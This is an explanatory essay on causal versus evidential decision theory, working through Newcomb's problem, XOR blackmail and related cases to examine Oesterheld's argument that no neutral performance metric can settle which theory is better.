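# Oesterheld on why no neutral performance metric settles causal versus evidential decision theory

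## Newcomb's problem and the two theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Under both of the best-known theories, the agent should pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best outcome. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. Philosophers have argued over the two for more than fifty years without reaching consensus.

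In a blog post of the late 2010s, "The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.", Caspar Oesterheld argues that the dispute between the two theories can't be settled by seeing which does better. He says that there is no agreed measure of which does better, even on a single problem, and that finding one is probably about as hard as finding the right theory. Oesterheld works mainly on game theory and on cooperation between AI systems. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab.

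### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000; the other is opaque. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents of what she takes. A predictor has already examined her and predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. It predicts correctly for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The agent knows all of this except what it predicted she would do.

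| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem needs some further assumptions, which Neal (2026) states in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody touches the boxes after the predictor fills them, and the agent then has ample time to think. She plays once, cares only about her own winnings, and values each extra dollar as much as the last.

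A less obvious condition is that, given her choice, nothing she knows about herself may tell her whether the predictor is likely to be right about her. Neal shows why this matters with a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is one and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so an evidential decision theorist would agree with a causal one that she should take the extra $1,000.

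### Two calculations

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a common form, which makes the difference easy to find. Let A be an act, let K range over the possible states of whatever the act cannot affect, and let u be the value of the outcome that A and K produce together. For Newcomb's problem the formulas reduce to these:

EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)

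CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K) × u(K, A)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the states". Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A, whereas Pr(K) is the probability of K, which stays the same whichever act she considers. The general version adds a second sum over the things the act does affect, and both theories weight each effect by its probability given the act and the background state. A follower of CDT thus weights outcomes by how likely the act is to bring them about, holding fixed what it cannot change. Newcomb's problem doesn't need the second sum, because the contents of the opaque box and the agent's choice together determine her winnings.

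For EDT, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By this reckoning one-boxing wins by $979,000. For CDT the agent needs a single probability that the box is full, whatever she goes on to do. Call it p:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

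Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so the agent does not even need to know what p is.

Suppose the agent follows CDT, knows that she will take both boxes, and so thinks it 99% likely that the predictor foresaw this. Then p is 0.01, and she values two-boxing at $11,000, the same figure as under EDT. The two theories differ here in the value of one-boxing, the option she turns down, which is $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT.

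The two theories conflict even if the predictor is barely better than chance. If R is the predictor's accuracy, EDT favours one-boxing whenever R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%. Neal doubts this, and argues that a predictor could pass the threshold today by sorting people into categories and looking up how others in each category had chosen.

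Neal argues that a predictor could achieve very high accuracy only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail, and that the agent could not then tell, while deliberating, whether she was the original or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the predictor to fill the box, and CDT too would favour one-boxing. The calculation above assumes that she can rule out being the simulation.

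### What each side holds

For evidential decision theorists, the point of deliberating is to find out how well things will go if one acts in a given way. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, explain that on this view someone working out what she would get from an act should consider only the worlds in which she performs it, and in those worlds the probability of a full box is Pr(K | A). An agent who one-boxes should therefore be almost certain of getting a million dollars, and should not believe the $10,000 figure that CDT assigns to one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, adds that EDT is theoretically attractive because conditional probability is well understood, while philosophers have long disputed what causation is. One-boxers also point to their winnings, an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?"

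The causal decision theorist replies that the prediction has already been made. The opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing, the agent gets its contents either way, and she controls only whether she also gets the $1,000. Schwarz supports this reply with an argument that goes back to Nozick. A friend who had looked inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty. The agent therefore knows what this friend would advise, and it seems perverse to do the opposite merely because no such friend is present. David Lewis, one of the architects of CDT, accused evidential decision theorists of "managing the news", by which he meant that they choose the act they would most welcome learning about, although it does nothing to bring about the good outcome.

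Both arguments are strong, and neither contains an arithmetic mistake. Both sides accept the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the choice does not influence what is in the box.

### Why everyday success does not separate them

In most choices, unlike Newcomb's problem, the two theories agree. Schwarz's chapter gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. This is the evidential calculation. If studying produces the whole difference in her chances, the causal calculation uses the same numbers, because passing is then an effect of studying and both theories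 treat effects the same way.

The two theories can recommend different acts only when an act is evidence about something it does not influence, so that Pr(K | A) differs from Pr(K), and the difference is large enough to change which act ranks highest. Carrying an umbrella, taking a prescribed medicine or comparing mortgages will seldom meet both conditions. We would therefore expect a follower of either theory to have a long record of good everyday decisions.

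Philosophers have looked for realistic cases in which the two theories disagree. The best-known case assumes, falsely, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a single gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. Schwarz assigns a value of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to both and −10 to cancer without smoking, and sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 if one smokes and 0.2 if one abstains. The evidential values are then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 because it does not affect whether one has the gene.

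Defenders of EDT answer that in any lifelike version the smoker would already have noticed her craving. The craving would give her all the available evidence about the gene, so lighting the cigarette would add none, and the two theories would agree again. This "tickle defence" may not cover every case, but it makes clear real-world disagreements hard to find. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), the theories disagree mainly in "exotic" problems, which typically involve a highly accurate predictor.

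### What a performance metric would do

Other fields often have a way of settling such arguments. Engineers who build a classifier, such as a program that separates spam from ordinary email, set aside thousands of messages that people have labelled and that were not used to build the program. They then run the program on these messages and measure the share it sorts correctly, which is called test-set accuracy. If one program scores 97% and its rival 95%, the rival's makers may object that the sample was odd, or that losing a real email is worse than letting an advertisement through. The score can still count against them because they can accept the labels without first accepting anything about how either program works.

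A performance metric for decision theory would be a rule that scores a choice, or a whole theory, by how well it does. Such a metric is appealing because causal and evidential decision theorists could agree on it beforehand, apply it to the cases and compare the scores, instead of trading intuitions about thought experiments.

Sjölander complains that authors rank the theories without saying what it means to perform well. On Newcomb's problem, James Joyce wrote that he was convinced CDT "has it right here", while Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares wrote that EDT gets such cases right and CDT gets them wrong. Sjölander thinks that without an explicit metric, such verdicts "risk being little more than subjective opinions". The theories' own formulas cannot serve as the metric, because they evaluate acts rather than the theories that select them, and a fair comparison needs one metric for all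 the theories.

Sjölander proposes such a measure. He supposes that a policymaker could make everyone in a population follow a given decision theory, perhaps through education, and scores each theory by the average payoff that would result. If people's beliefs are accurate, the measure gives an answer in Newcomb's problem, but that answer depends on how much the policymaker's intervention would change the predictor's forecasts, which the usual story leaves open. With $1,000 in one box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, CDT scores higher only if imposing it instead of EDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor that used only age, sex and schooling would make the same forecasts under either theory, so CDT would score $1,000 higher per person. If the predictor could detect which theory people had been taught, EDT would almost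 certainly score higher.

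## Oesterheld's argument that choosing a metric means choosing a theory

Sjölander calls his measure objective, but he also grants that the right measure "depends on the perspective we adopt", and he adopts a policymaker's. His score is made for designing a curriculum for a population, so someone facing the two boxes may reasonably ask why she should use it to decide what to take.

Oesterheld writes in his post that there is "no agreed-upon metric to compare decision theories", and no way to tell, even for a particular problem, whether one theory or its recommendation does better than another. In his view, this is why the debate is at least partly philosophical. He suggests that finding a metric is "decision theory-complete", meaning that it is probably as hard as choosing between the theories. He adds that it is fairly easy to map between plausible metrics and plausible theories.

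The claim about agreement describes the state of the field, and anyone could refute it by producing a metric that both camps accept. It is a strong claim because it applies even when everyone agrees to consider only Newcomb's problem. Comparing theories across many problems raises a separate difficulty, which a contributor to the forum thread *How can we compare decision theories?* sketched. If theories A and B differ, they recommend different choices in at least one situation. A predictor could simulate an agent in that situation and put $1,000,000 in an envelope for her only if she chose as B recommends. Followers of A would then miss out, but another predictor could reward only A's choice instead. No theory therefore earns the most in every conceivable problem, and an overall score depends on which problems one includes.

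"Complete" is a term from computer science, which Oesterheld admits he is butchering. Roughly, a problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and an efficient way of solving it would also give an efficient way of solving all the others. Presumably the term applies here because metrics and decision theories can be translated into each other. The rule for choosing that would score highest on a metric is a theory, and the expected value that a theory assigns to each act can be used as a metric. If both translations are easy, whoever finds the right metric has nearly found the right theory, so finding the metric cannot be much easier than finding the theory.

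This reasoning applies only to a metric that ranks the options in every disputed case. Causal and evidential decision theorists would agree that a person who burns a $100 note for no reason does worse than one who keeps it. That partial standard rules out some foolish theories, but it doesn't help anyone choose between one box and two in Newcomb's problem.

### Two hundred players

Two reasonable scores can diverge even when everyone agrees on the facts. In an invented tournament, for example, a hundred one-boxers and a hundred two-boxers each play Newcomb's problem once, and the predictor makes one mistake in each group.

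| | Full box | Empty box | Average winnings | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 players get $1,000,000 | 1 player gets $0 | $990,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 player gets $1,001,000 | 99 players get $1,000 | $11,000 | $0 |

One-boxers have far higher average winnings, and the averages match the expected values that EDT assigns to the two acts. The shortfall in the last column is the difference between the most each player could have won, given what was actually in the opaque box, and what she did win. Two-boxing does better on this metric. Every one-boxer, including the 99 millionaires, could have won another $1,000 by taking both boxes. No two-boxer could have won more than she did, because the 99 who found the opaque box empty would have won nothing if they had taken only that box.

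Regrouping the players by whether their boxes were full or empty can also produce the causal verdict. Among the hundred players with full boxes, the one two-boxer got $1,000 more than each of the 99 one-boxers. Among the hundred with empty boxes, the two-boxers again got $1,000 more. If full and empty boxes are weighted equally for both one-boxers and two-boxers, two-boxing averages $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000.

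Statisticians routinely make this sort of adjustment. Sjölander describes the smoking gene as a standard example of confounding, since it would make a harmless habit look dangerous. A causal decision theorist sees the state of the opaque box as the same kind of background difference between the groups, which one must remove before comparing the acts. An evidential decision theorist will answer that the adjustment removes what the player wants to know, because she is about to join one of the groups, and in one of them nearly everybody finds a million dollars. To decide whether to adjust, a scorer must decide whether to weight the box's possible states by their probability given the act or by a probability that is the same for both acts, which is how the two theories' formulas differ.

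Contributors to online forums had made similar points before Oesterheld's post. One explained that two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up with more money, but also ask how much of each player's money came from her decision and how much came from being the type of person the predictor favours. On this view, the one-boxer's decision earned her nothing and the two-boxer's earned her $1,000. Another contributor observed that followers of the rival theories have different ideas of what an "optimal solution" is.

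### The termite letter

A problem known as XOR blackmail shows that there are more than two metrics to choose from, although the tournament might suggest just one for each theory. A house has a 1% chance of hidden termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A truthful and perfectly accurate predictor knows whether the termites are there and how the owner would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both (an "exclusive or", or XOR). The owner knows this rule. Paying would not affect whether the house has termites.

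| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Over all owners, the average losses are these:

Payers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refusers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

Refusing is better by $990. If we count only the owners who receive a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, so paying looks better by $999,000.

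EDT ranks the options the same way as the average over letters. An owner who has received the letter can infer that her house is sound if she pays and has termites if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't change whether the house has termites and leaves her $1,000 poorer either way.

The average over all owners also favours refusing, but it isn't CDT's metric, because the same method of averaging over everybody of a given kind favoured one-boxing in the tournament. This method scores a policy, a plan for what an agent does in each situation she might face, including those in which no letter comes. It fits a third sort of theory, the "updateless" kind. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) places theories on two axes, one running from evidential to causal and the other from "updateful" to "updateless". An updateful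 agent looks for the best act given her evidence, while an updateless one follows the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived. An updateless follower of EDT would take one box and refuse to pay, as would a follower of functional decision theory (FDT), the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

| Metric | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Theory that fits |
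|---|---|---|---|
| Average among people with the same evidence who act alike | One-box | Pay | EDT |
| Shortfall from the best act, given what the act cannot affect | Two-box | Refuse | CDT |
| Average among all people with the same policy | One-box | Refuse | Updateless EDT, FDT |

There may be more rows. An older scheme, which the 2023 paper simplifies, has another axis for whether the agent takes herself to control one physical act or the output of an algorithm that may run in many places. This gives eight combinations, though they may not all be distinct theories. The extra axis seems to make no difference for an evidentialist, because evidence about what she decides now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations.

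### Is refusing obviously right?

Many people feel sure that paying is a mistake in this problem, and some think the problem refutes EDT. In an online discussion, one critic of EDT proposed demonstrating this by having 1,000 people play, half with termites and half without, and seeing who does best.

We can calculate the results in advance. If all 1,000 are payers, the 500 with sound houses get letters and pay $1,000 each, the 500 with termites lose $1,000,000 each, and the average loss is $500,500. If all are refusers, the average loss is $500,000. The critic is right that refusing saves money, an average of $500 per person. But among those who received a letter, the 500 payers lost $1,000 each and the 500 refusers lost $1,000,000 each. An evidentialist who asked what to do on receiving a letter would look at this part of the results and conclude that EDT had won.

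The critic can reasonably reply that letters reach payers only when their houses are sound and refusers only when their houses have termites. Comparing people who got letters therefore means comparing sound houses with infested ones, and no payer's money saved a house. This seems a strong reason to refuse, but it assumes that an act deserves no credit for a state it didn't influence. Someone who applies that assumption to the 200 players must also give one-boxers no credit for their millions, and ends up taking both boxes. A person who wants to take one box and refuse to pay needs a different reason, such as the claim that we should judge policies rather than acts.

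Another objection to EDT uses the theory's own calculation. Before any letter arrives, a follower of EDT would bind herself to refuse to pay if she could, because that lowers her expected loss by $990. Once the letter comes, she wants to pay. This reversal looks like a defect, but CDT produces one too. Before the predictor examines her, a follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box if she could, and once the boxes are in place she wants both. Anyone who thinks such a reversal disqualifies a theory must reject both EDT and CDT in their usual forms, and has in effect accepted the policy metric.

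Even so, the intuition against paying may well be sound, and philosophers routinely count intuitions about cases as evidence for or against a theory. But the metric was meant to replace that kind of evidence, and here we need the intuition to choose the metric.

### Metrics that produce theories

Sjölander's paper is an example of how directly a metric can lead to a theory. After defining his measure, he introduces a new theory, personal decision theory, under which an agent maximises her estimate of her own outcome rather than a population average. He then proves that no theory scores higher on the measure than personal decision theory, assuming that the beliefs each theory uses are correct and that holding a theory affects a person's outcomes only through the act it recommends. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT.

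Suppose that 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off abstaining, and that each person gets 1 for the better act and 0 for the worse. Followers of CDT, as Sjölander defines it, choose by the population average, so they all smoke and average 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory each choose the act that is better for them, so they average 1.

The proof gives an evidentialist no reason to switch theories. Sjölander measures what would happen if someone intervened to change which theory people hold, which is a causal measure, and an evidentialist may doubt that it is the right one. The assumption about beliefs also favors the new theory, whose followers know exactly how each act would turn out for them, while followers of CDT and EDT know only averages. In Newcomb's problem, the guarantee fails if the predictor can detect which theory a person holds, because the theory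 then affects her winnings through the prediction as well as through her act.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, gives an example that favours EDT. He shows that an agent who learns to repeat whatever has gone well before will behave as EDT recommends. He calls the result trivial to prove but notes that people often find it surprising. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that defenders of FDT say it outperforms its rivals without giving an independent criterion for outperforming. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, make a similar complaint about beliefs as well as decisions.

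### Whether there is a right theory to find

Oesterheld is right to qualify his argument with "plausible", "probably" and "fairly easy". A proof would have to specify which metrics count as plausible and what it means for one philosophical task to be as hard as another. The examples above make the mapping look easy for a handful of metrics, but they don't rule out an undiscovered metric that both camps would find compelling.

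One theory could still be correct even if choosing a metric is as hard as choosing a theory, because two equally hard tasks can both have solutions. If a philosophical argument established CDT, it would also establish that we should score people by their shortfall.

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is any fact about which decision theory is better. Its author compares the debate to arguments over the best programming language. The post lists eight ways to make "theory X is better than theory Y" precise. On one reading, we imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's nature at the moment of choice, so the predictor's forecast may no longer match what she does. CDT then does better in Newcomb's problem. On another, we look at actual agents and ask whether those whose choices more often match a theory's recommendations do better. That reading favours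 EDT, and the author remarks that it is practically the definition of EDT. Other readings concern agents who consciously apply a theory, or programmers who build agents that reason in a certain way. The author thinks that once we specify which reading we mean, there is nothing left to debate.

Part of the case for this view is a joke about a man who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" recommends that he float gently to the ground. It would be silly to praise the theory for this, even though floating would be better than falling, because he can't choose to float. The author thinks Newcomb's problem has a milder form of the same defect, since we are supposed to treat the choice as free while assuming that the agent's makeup already settles it. Our everyday sense of a "better choice" may not apply to such a case.

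Oesterheld calls this a strong prima facie case and not a proof. That seems right, because a question can have eight readings and still have one that matters most to a person deciding what to do. A commenter on the post compared the situation to chemistry. Before people knew about elements and molecules, they had several ways of classifying materials, each useful for something, and might have concluded that none was best. Modern chemistry then turned out to be far more accurate and useful than any of them. We don't know whether decision theory will have a similar breakthrough, and Oesterheld's argument is compatible with either outcome.

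### Hedging between the theories

A person who can't settle the question may still have to act. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld and two co-authors propose that she should hedge, weighting each theory by how likely she thinks it is to be correct and how much is at stake if it is. Vallinder (2020) presented the argument in a talk of the same title. The proposal assumes that one can be more or less confident about which theory is correct, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the question has no answer.

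MacAskill and colleagues' main case replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. One box holds a single dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the other holds ten doses if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is better by about nine lives according to EDT, and two-boxing is better by one life according to CDT. The universe is probably very large and may contain many similar people facing similar choices. Under EDT, an altruist's choice is also evidence about what they will do. If a thousand others were sure to choose as she does, the evidential advantage would grow to roughly 9,000 lives, while the causal advantage would still be one life because she has no influence on the others. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that she should typically follow EDT even if she has much more confidence in CDT.

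Hedging of this kind needs a common scale for the two theories' values, as the authors acknowledge. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under EDT and $1,000 less under CDT. If a dollar of expected value counts the same under both theories, an agent who weights each theory's values by her confidence in it should take one box if she gives EDT more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. If a dollar under CDT counted a thousand times as much, the threshold would be about 50.5%. We cannot work out the right exchange rate from the players' winnings. The authors offer a way to set it, so the difficulty may have a solution, but it closely resembles the lack of a neutral metric.

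Some cases can be settled without an exchange rate between the two theories' values. Suppose that the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque one holds $1,000,000 if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. EDT values both options at $990,000, while CDT values two-boxing at $980,000 more than one-boxing. Even someone who is 90% confident in EDT then has a reason to take both boxes and none to take only one.

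MacAskill and colleagues also describe a choice in which hedging seems sensible although both theories advise against it. Before choosing between the boxes of medicine, the agent can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that reveals the correct decision theory. She will forget its contents afterwards, so it can only help her with this one choice. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, and each rates its own recommendation as worse if she buys the book first, so both count the purchase as a waste of $5. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless not to buy the book when lives are at stake, and most readers will probably agree. But a metric that scored buying it as better would have to come from somewhere other than EDT or CDT, and she would need a reason to trust that metric too.

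## The view that the richer agent chose better

Many one-boxers think money is a metric that needs no special defence, because everyone who plays Newcomb's problem wants it. One-boxers predictably leave with more money, so they conclude that one-boxing is the better choice. The argument takes its name from the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price put it in four steps, which Weatherson (2024) repeats in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* In substance they are:

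1. One-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everybody, including the two-boxers, can see this in advance.
3. One-boxing is therefore the option that foreseeably pays better.
4. CDT therefore tells its followers to choose an option that foreseeably pays worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Both sides accept the averages, so the argument depends on why a better average should indicate a better choice. One answer is that the rational choice is simply the one with the highest expected return. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that "expected return" here means the value EDT assigns, so this version assumes what it should prove. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which holds that EDT's followers end up richer because EDT gives them good advice.

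In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow's dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer gives a further reason to care about averages. A player can be unlucky in one round, but over many rounds their average winnings almost certainly come close to the expected value. If an act is rational once, it is rational whenever the same choice comes up, so the one-boxer can assess a single uncertain choice by imagining a long series of rounds with a nearly certain result. With a 90% reliable predictor, one-boxers would average about $900,000 a round and two-boxers about $101,000.

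### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, turns the taunt into a method for evaluating decision theories. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical researcher who gives patients a drug and records what happens. The decision theorist's experiments are imaginary, because the description of a problem settles who tends to win what, but she too must choose which variable to change. If she changes the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If she changes the agent's decision theory before an accurate predictor examines the agent, theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more. Greene concludes that someone who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing.

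He tests theories because weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, and it would be odd if her rationality could too. Once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the agents who do best should be the rational ones. He finds a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling's work. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and choosing at random would win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling considered the rule that succeeds to be the rational one, whatever the reasoning behind it.

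The method differs from EDT. In the smoking-gene case, neither abstaining nor holding a theory that recommends it changes who has the gene. Abstainers lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing, so Greene counts abstaining as irrational.

Even so, Greene's approach leaves open which experiment to run. He describes one that tests the causal effects of acts, one that tests acts while letting the prediction vary with them, and one that tests theories. He grants that each has a rationale. A two-boxer can agree that holding another theory last week would have been useful and still say that her question today is which boxes to take.

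Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar standard in their case for FDT. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz's critique of their work, they hold that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended one act or another. Suppose she and her clone are under arrest. Each will serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing shortens her sentence whatever the clone does, so CDT recommends it. But if both follow FDT, its recommendation applies to both, so it recommends silence and each serves one year.

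FDT also goes further than Greene's experiments, because it recommends one-boxing even when the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. FDT does not require any influence on the past. No theory the agent adopts can have influenced such a forecast, and Greene says that an experiment on this case would test whatever produced the agent instead of her decision-making.

### What the two-boxers had on offer

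Causalists usually reply that the winnings of the two groups are not comparable. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis wrote that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Like the two-boxers in the 200-player tournament, they took all the money there was. Wells traces the reply to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and notes that James Joyce endorsed it in 1999.

Wells illustrates the point with a game called Bluecomb, in which the opaque box holds a million dollars if an observer judged that the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who leaves the $1,000 behind every month will become much richer than a green-eyed one who always takes both boxes, but nobody would credit her choices for the difference. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to detect a neural property common among one-boxers. He thinks this property plays the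 same role as blue eyes.

An evidentialist will notice that choosing gives the player in Newcomb's problem evidence about the box, but gives the Bluecomb player none, because she already knows the colour of her eyes. Wells agrees that EDT would have the Bluecomb player take both. Whether this difference matters is the original dispute, so the analogy should persuade only those who already think it doesn't.

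Lewis conceded something close to this. He had hoped to show that, on any account of rationality, a predictor could reward irrational choices, so that wealth would be a poor guide to rationality for everyone. He imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave a million dollars for whoever it expects to violate EDT. But the announcement makes the rewarded choice the best one by EDT's own calculation, so making that choice no longer violates EDT and the scenario is contradictory. An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that irrational choices ever predictably make people rich. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff.

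The reply may also commit its defenders to a view about free will. Ahmed calls the reply the "opportunity defence" and argues that anyone who uses it must say that certain opportunities exist in Frankfurt cases. In these thought experiments, a person acts on her own initiative, but a hidden mechanism would make her do the same thing if she wavered. Many philosophers take these cases to show that she could not have done otherwise.

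### A game with equal opportunities

If unequal opportunities make the comparison unfair, we could look for a game that gives everyone the same opportunities. Wells constructs such a game, in which he thinks EDT's followers end up poorer. A fair coin flip determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying does not improve the contents.

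A predictor, which we can assume is perfect, has forecast whether she will pay for the box and has set a light accordingly. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expects her to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. Before deciding about the box, the player can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

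| EDT's value for each act | Take the box free | Pay $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the light | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Light on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

The second row shows how the light misleads her. If the light is on and she pays, the predictor expected her to pay and would have turned the light off if the box held the bill. So the box must hold the check, and she gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box free, it has a one-in-three chance of holding the bill, and her expected gain is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667. So an evidentialist who looks will pay for the box, and the third row shows that she will also pay if the light is off. Foreseeing this, she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks, ignores the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

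The coin toss affects both players in the same way, so Wells holds that only their decisions can explain the gap in wealth. Some would attribute the gap to the evidentialist's inability to commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist can't commit in advance either and still does well.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which his claim is true. He extracts four problems from the example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well in each. He also offers a case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities to make money as EDT's followers but end up worse off. As Weatherson explains the first objection, the two players start with different evidence, because each knows which theory she will use once she sees the light, so we are not comparing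 two responses to the same situation.

Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer who knows herself expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If that difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes the original comparison unfair too. This seems right, and it means the evidentialist must either give up the taunt or accept that it also applies to her.

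### When evidentialists end up poorer

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor still puts in the million only if it expects the player to take one box, but she now sees the contents before she chooses. Her choice therefore gives her no evidence about them, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Followers of both theories nearly always find the million missing. Followers of FDT take one box whatever they see, and usually leave with $1,000,000. Meacham (2010) adds in *Binding and Its Consequences* that the game must exclude some players, such as anyone who would take one box only if the million is missing, because no prediction about her could be correct.

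Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which agents who follow CDT seem to do better than those who follow EDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game the agent must bet on one of the teams.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. If she is going to win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she is going to lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox either way. The announcement doesn't affect the game, and Arntzenius holds that a follower of CDT will ignore it and bet on the Yankees. Over ten games, the follower of CDT can expect to be $7 ahead and a follower of EDT $7 behind.

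According to *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz's blog post on Ahmed's 2014 book, Ahmed answers both cases by counting an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from her evidence when she chooses. A player who sees that the million is missing can't foresee getting it by any choice. A bettor who has heard that she will win can foresee winning $2 by backing the Red Sox and $1 by backing the Yankees. Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always do better. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), Ahmed and Price likewise object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts, and call his example subtly incoherent.

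Arntzenius acknowledged another weakness of the example in a footnote, and Wells, who himself rejects EDT, works it out in detail. Suppose a follower of CDT hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees. She should infer that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT she should switch. If she now expects to bet on the Red Sox, she should infer that the Yankees will win and switch back. The steady 70-cent profit therefore depends on her having no opinion about which bet she will make.

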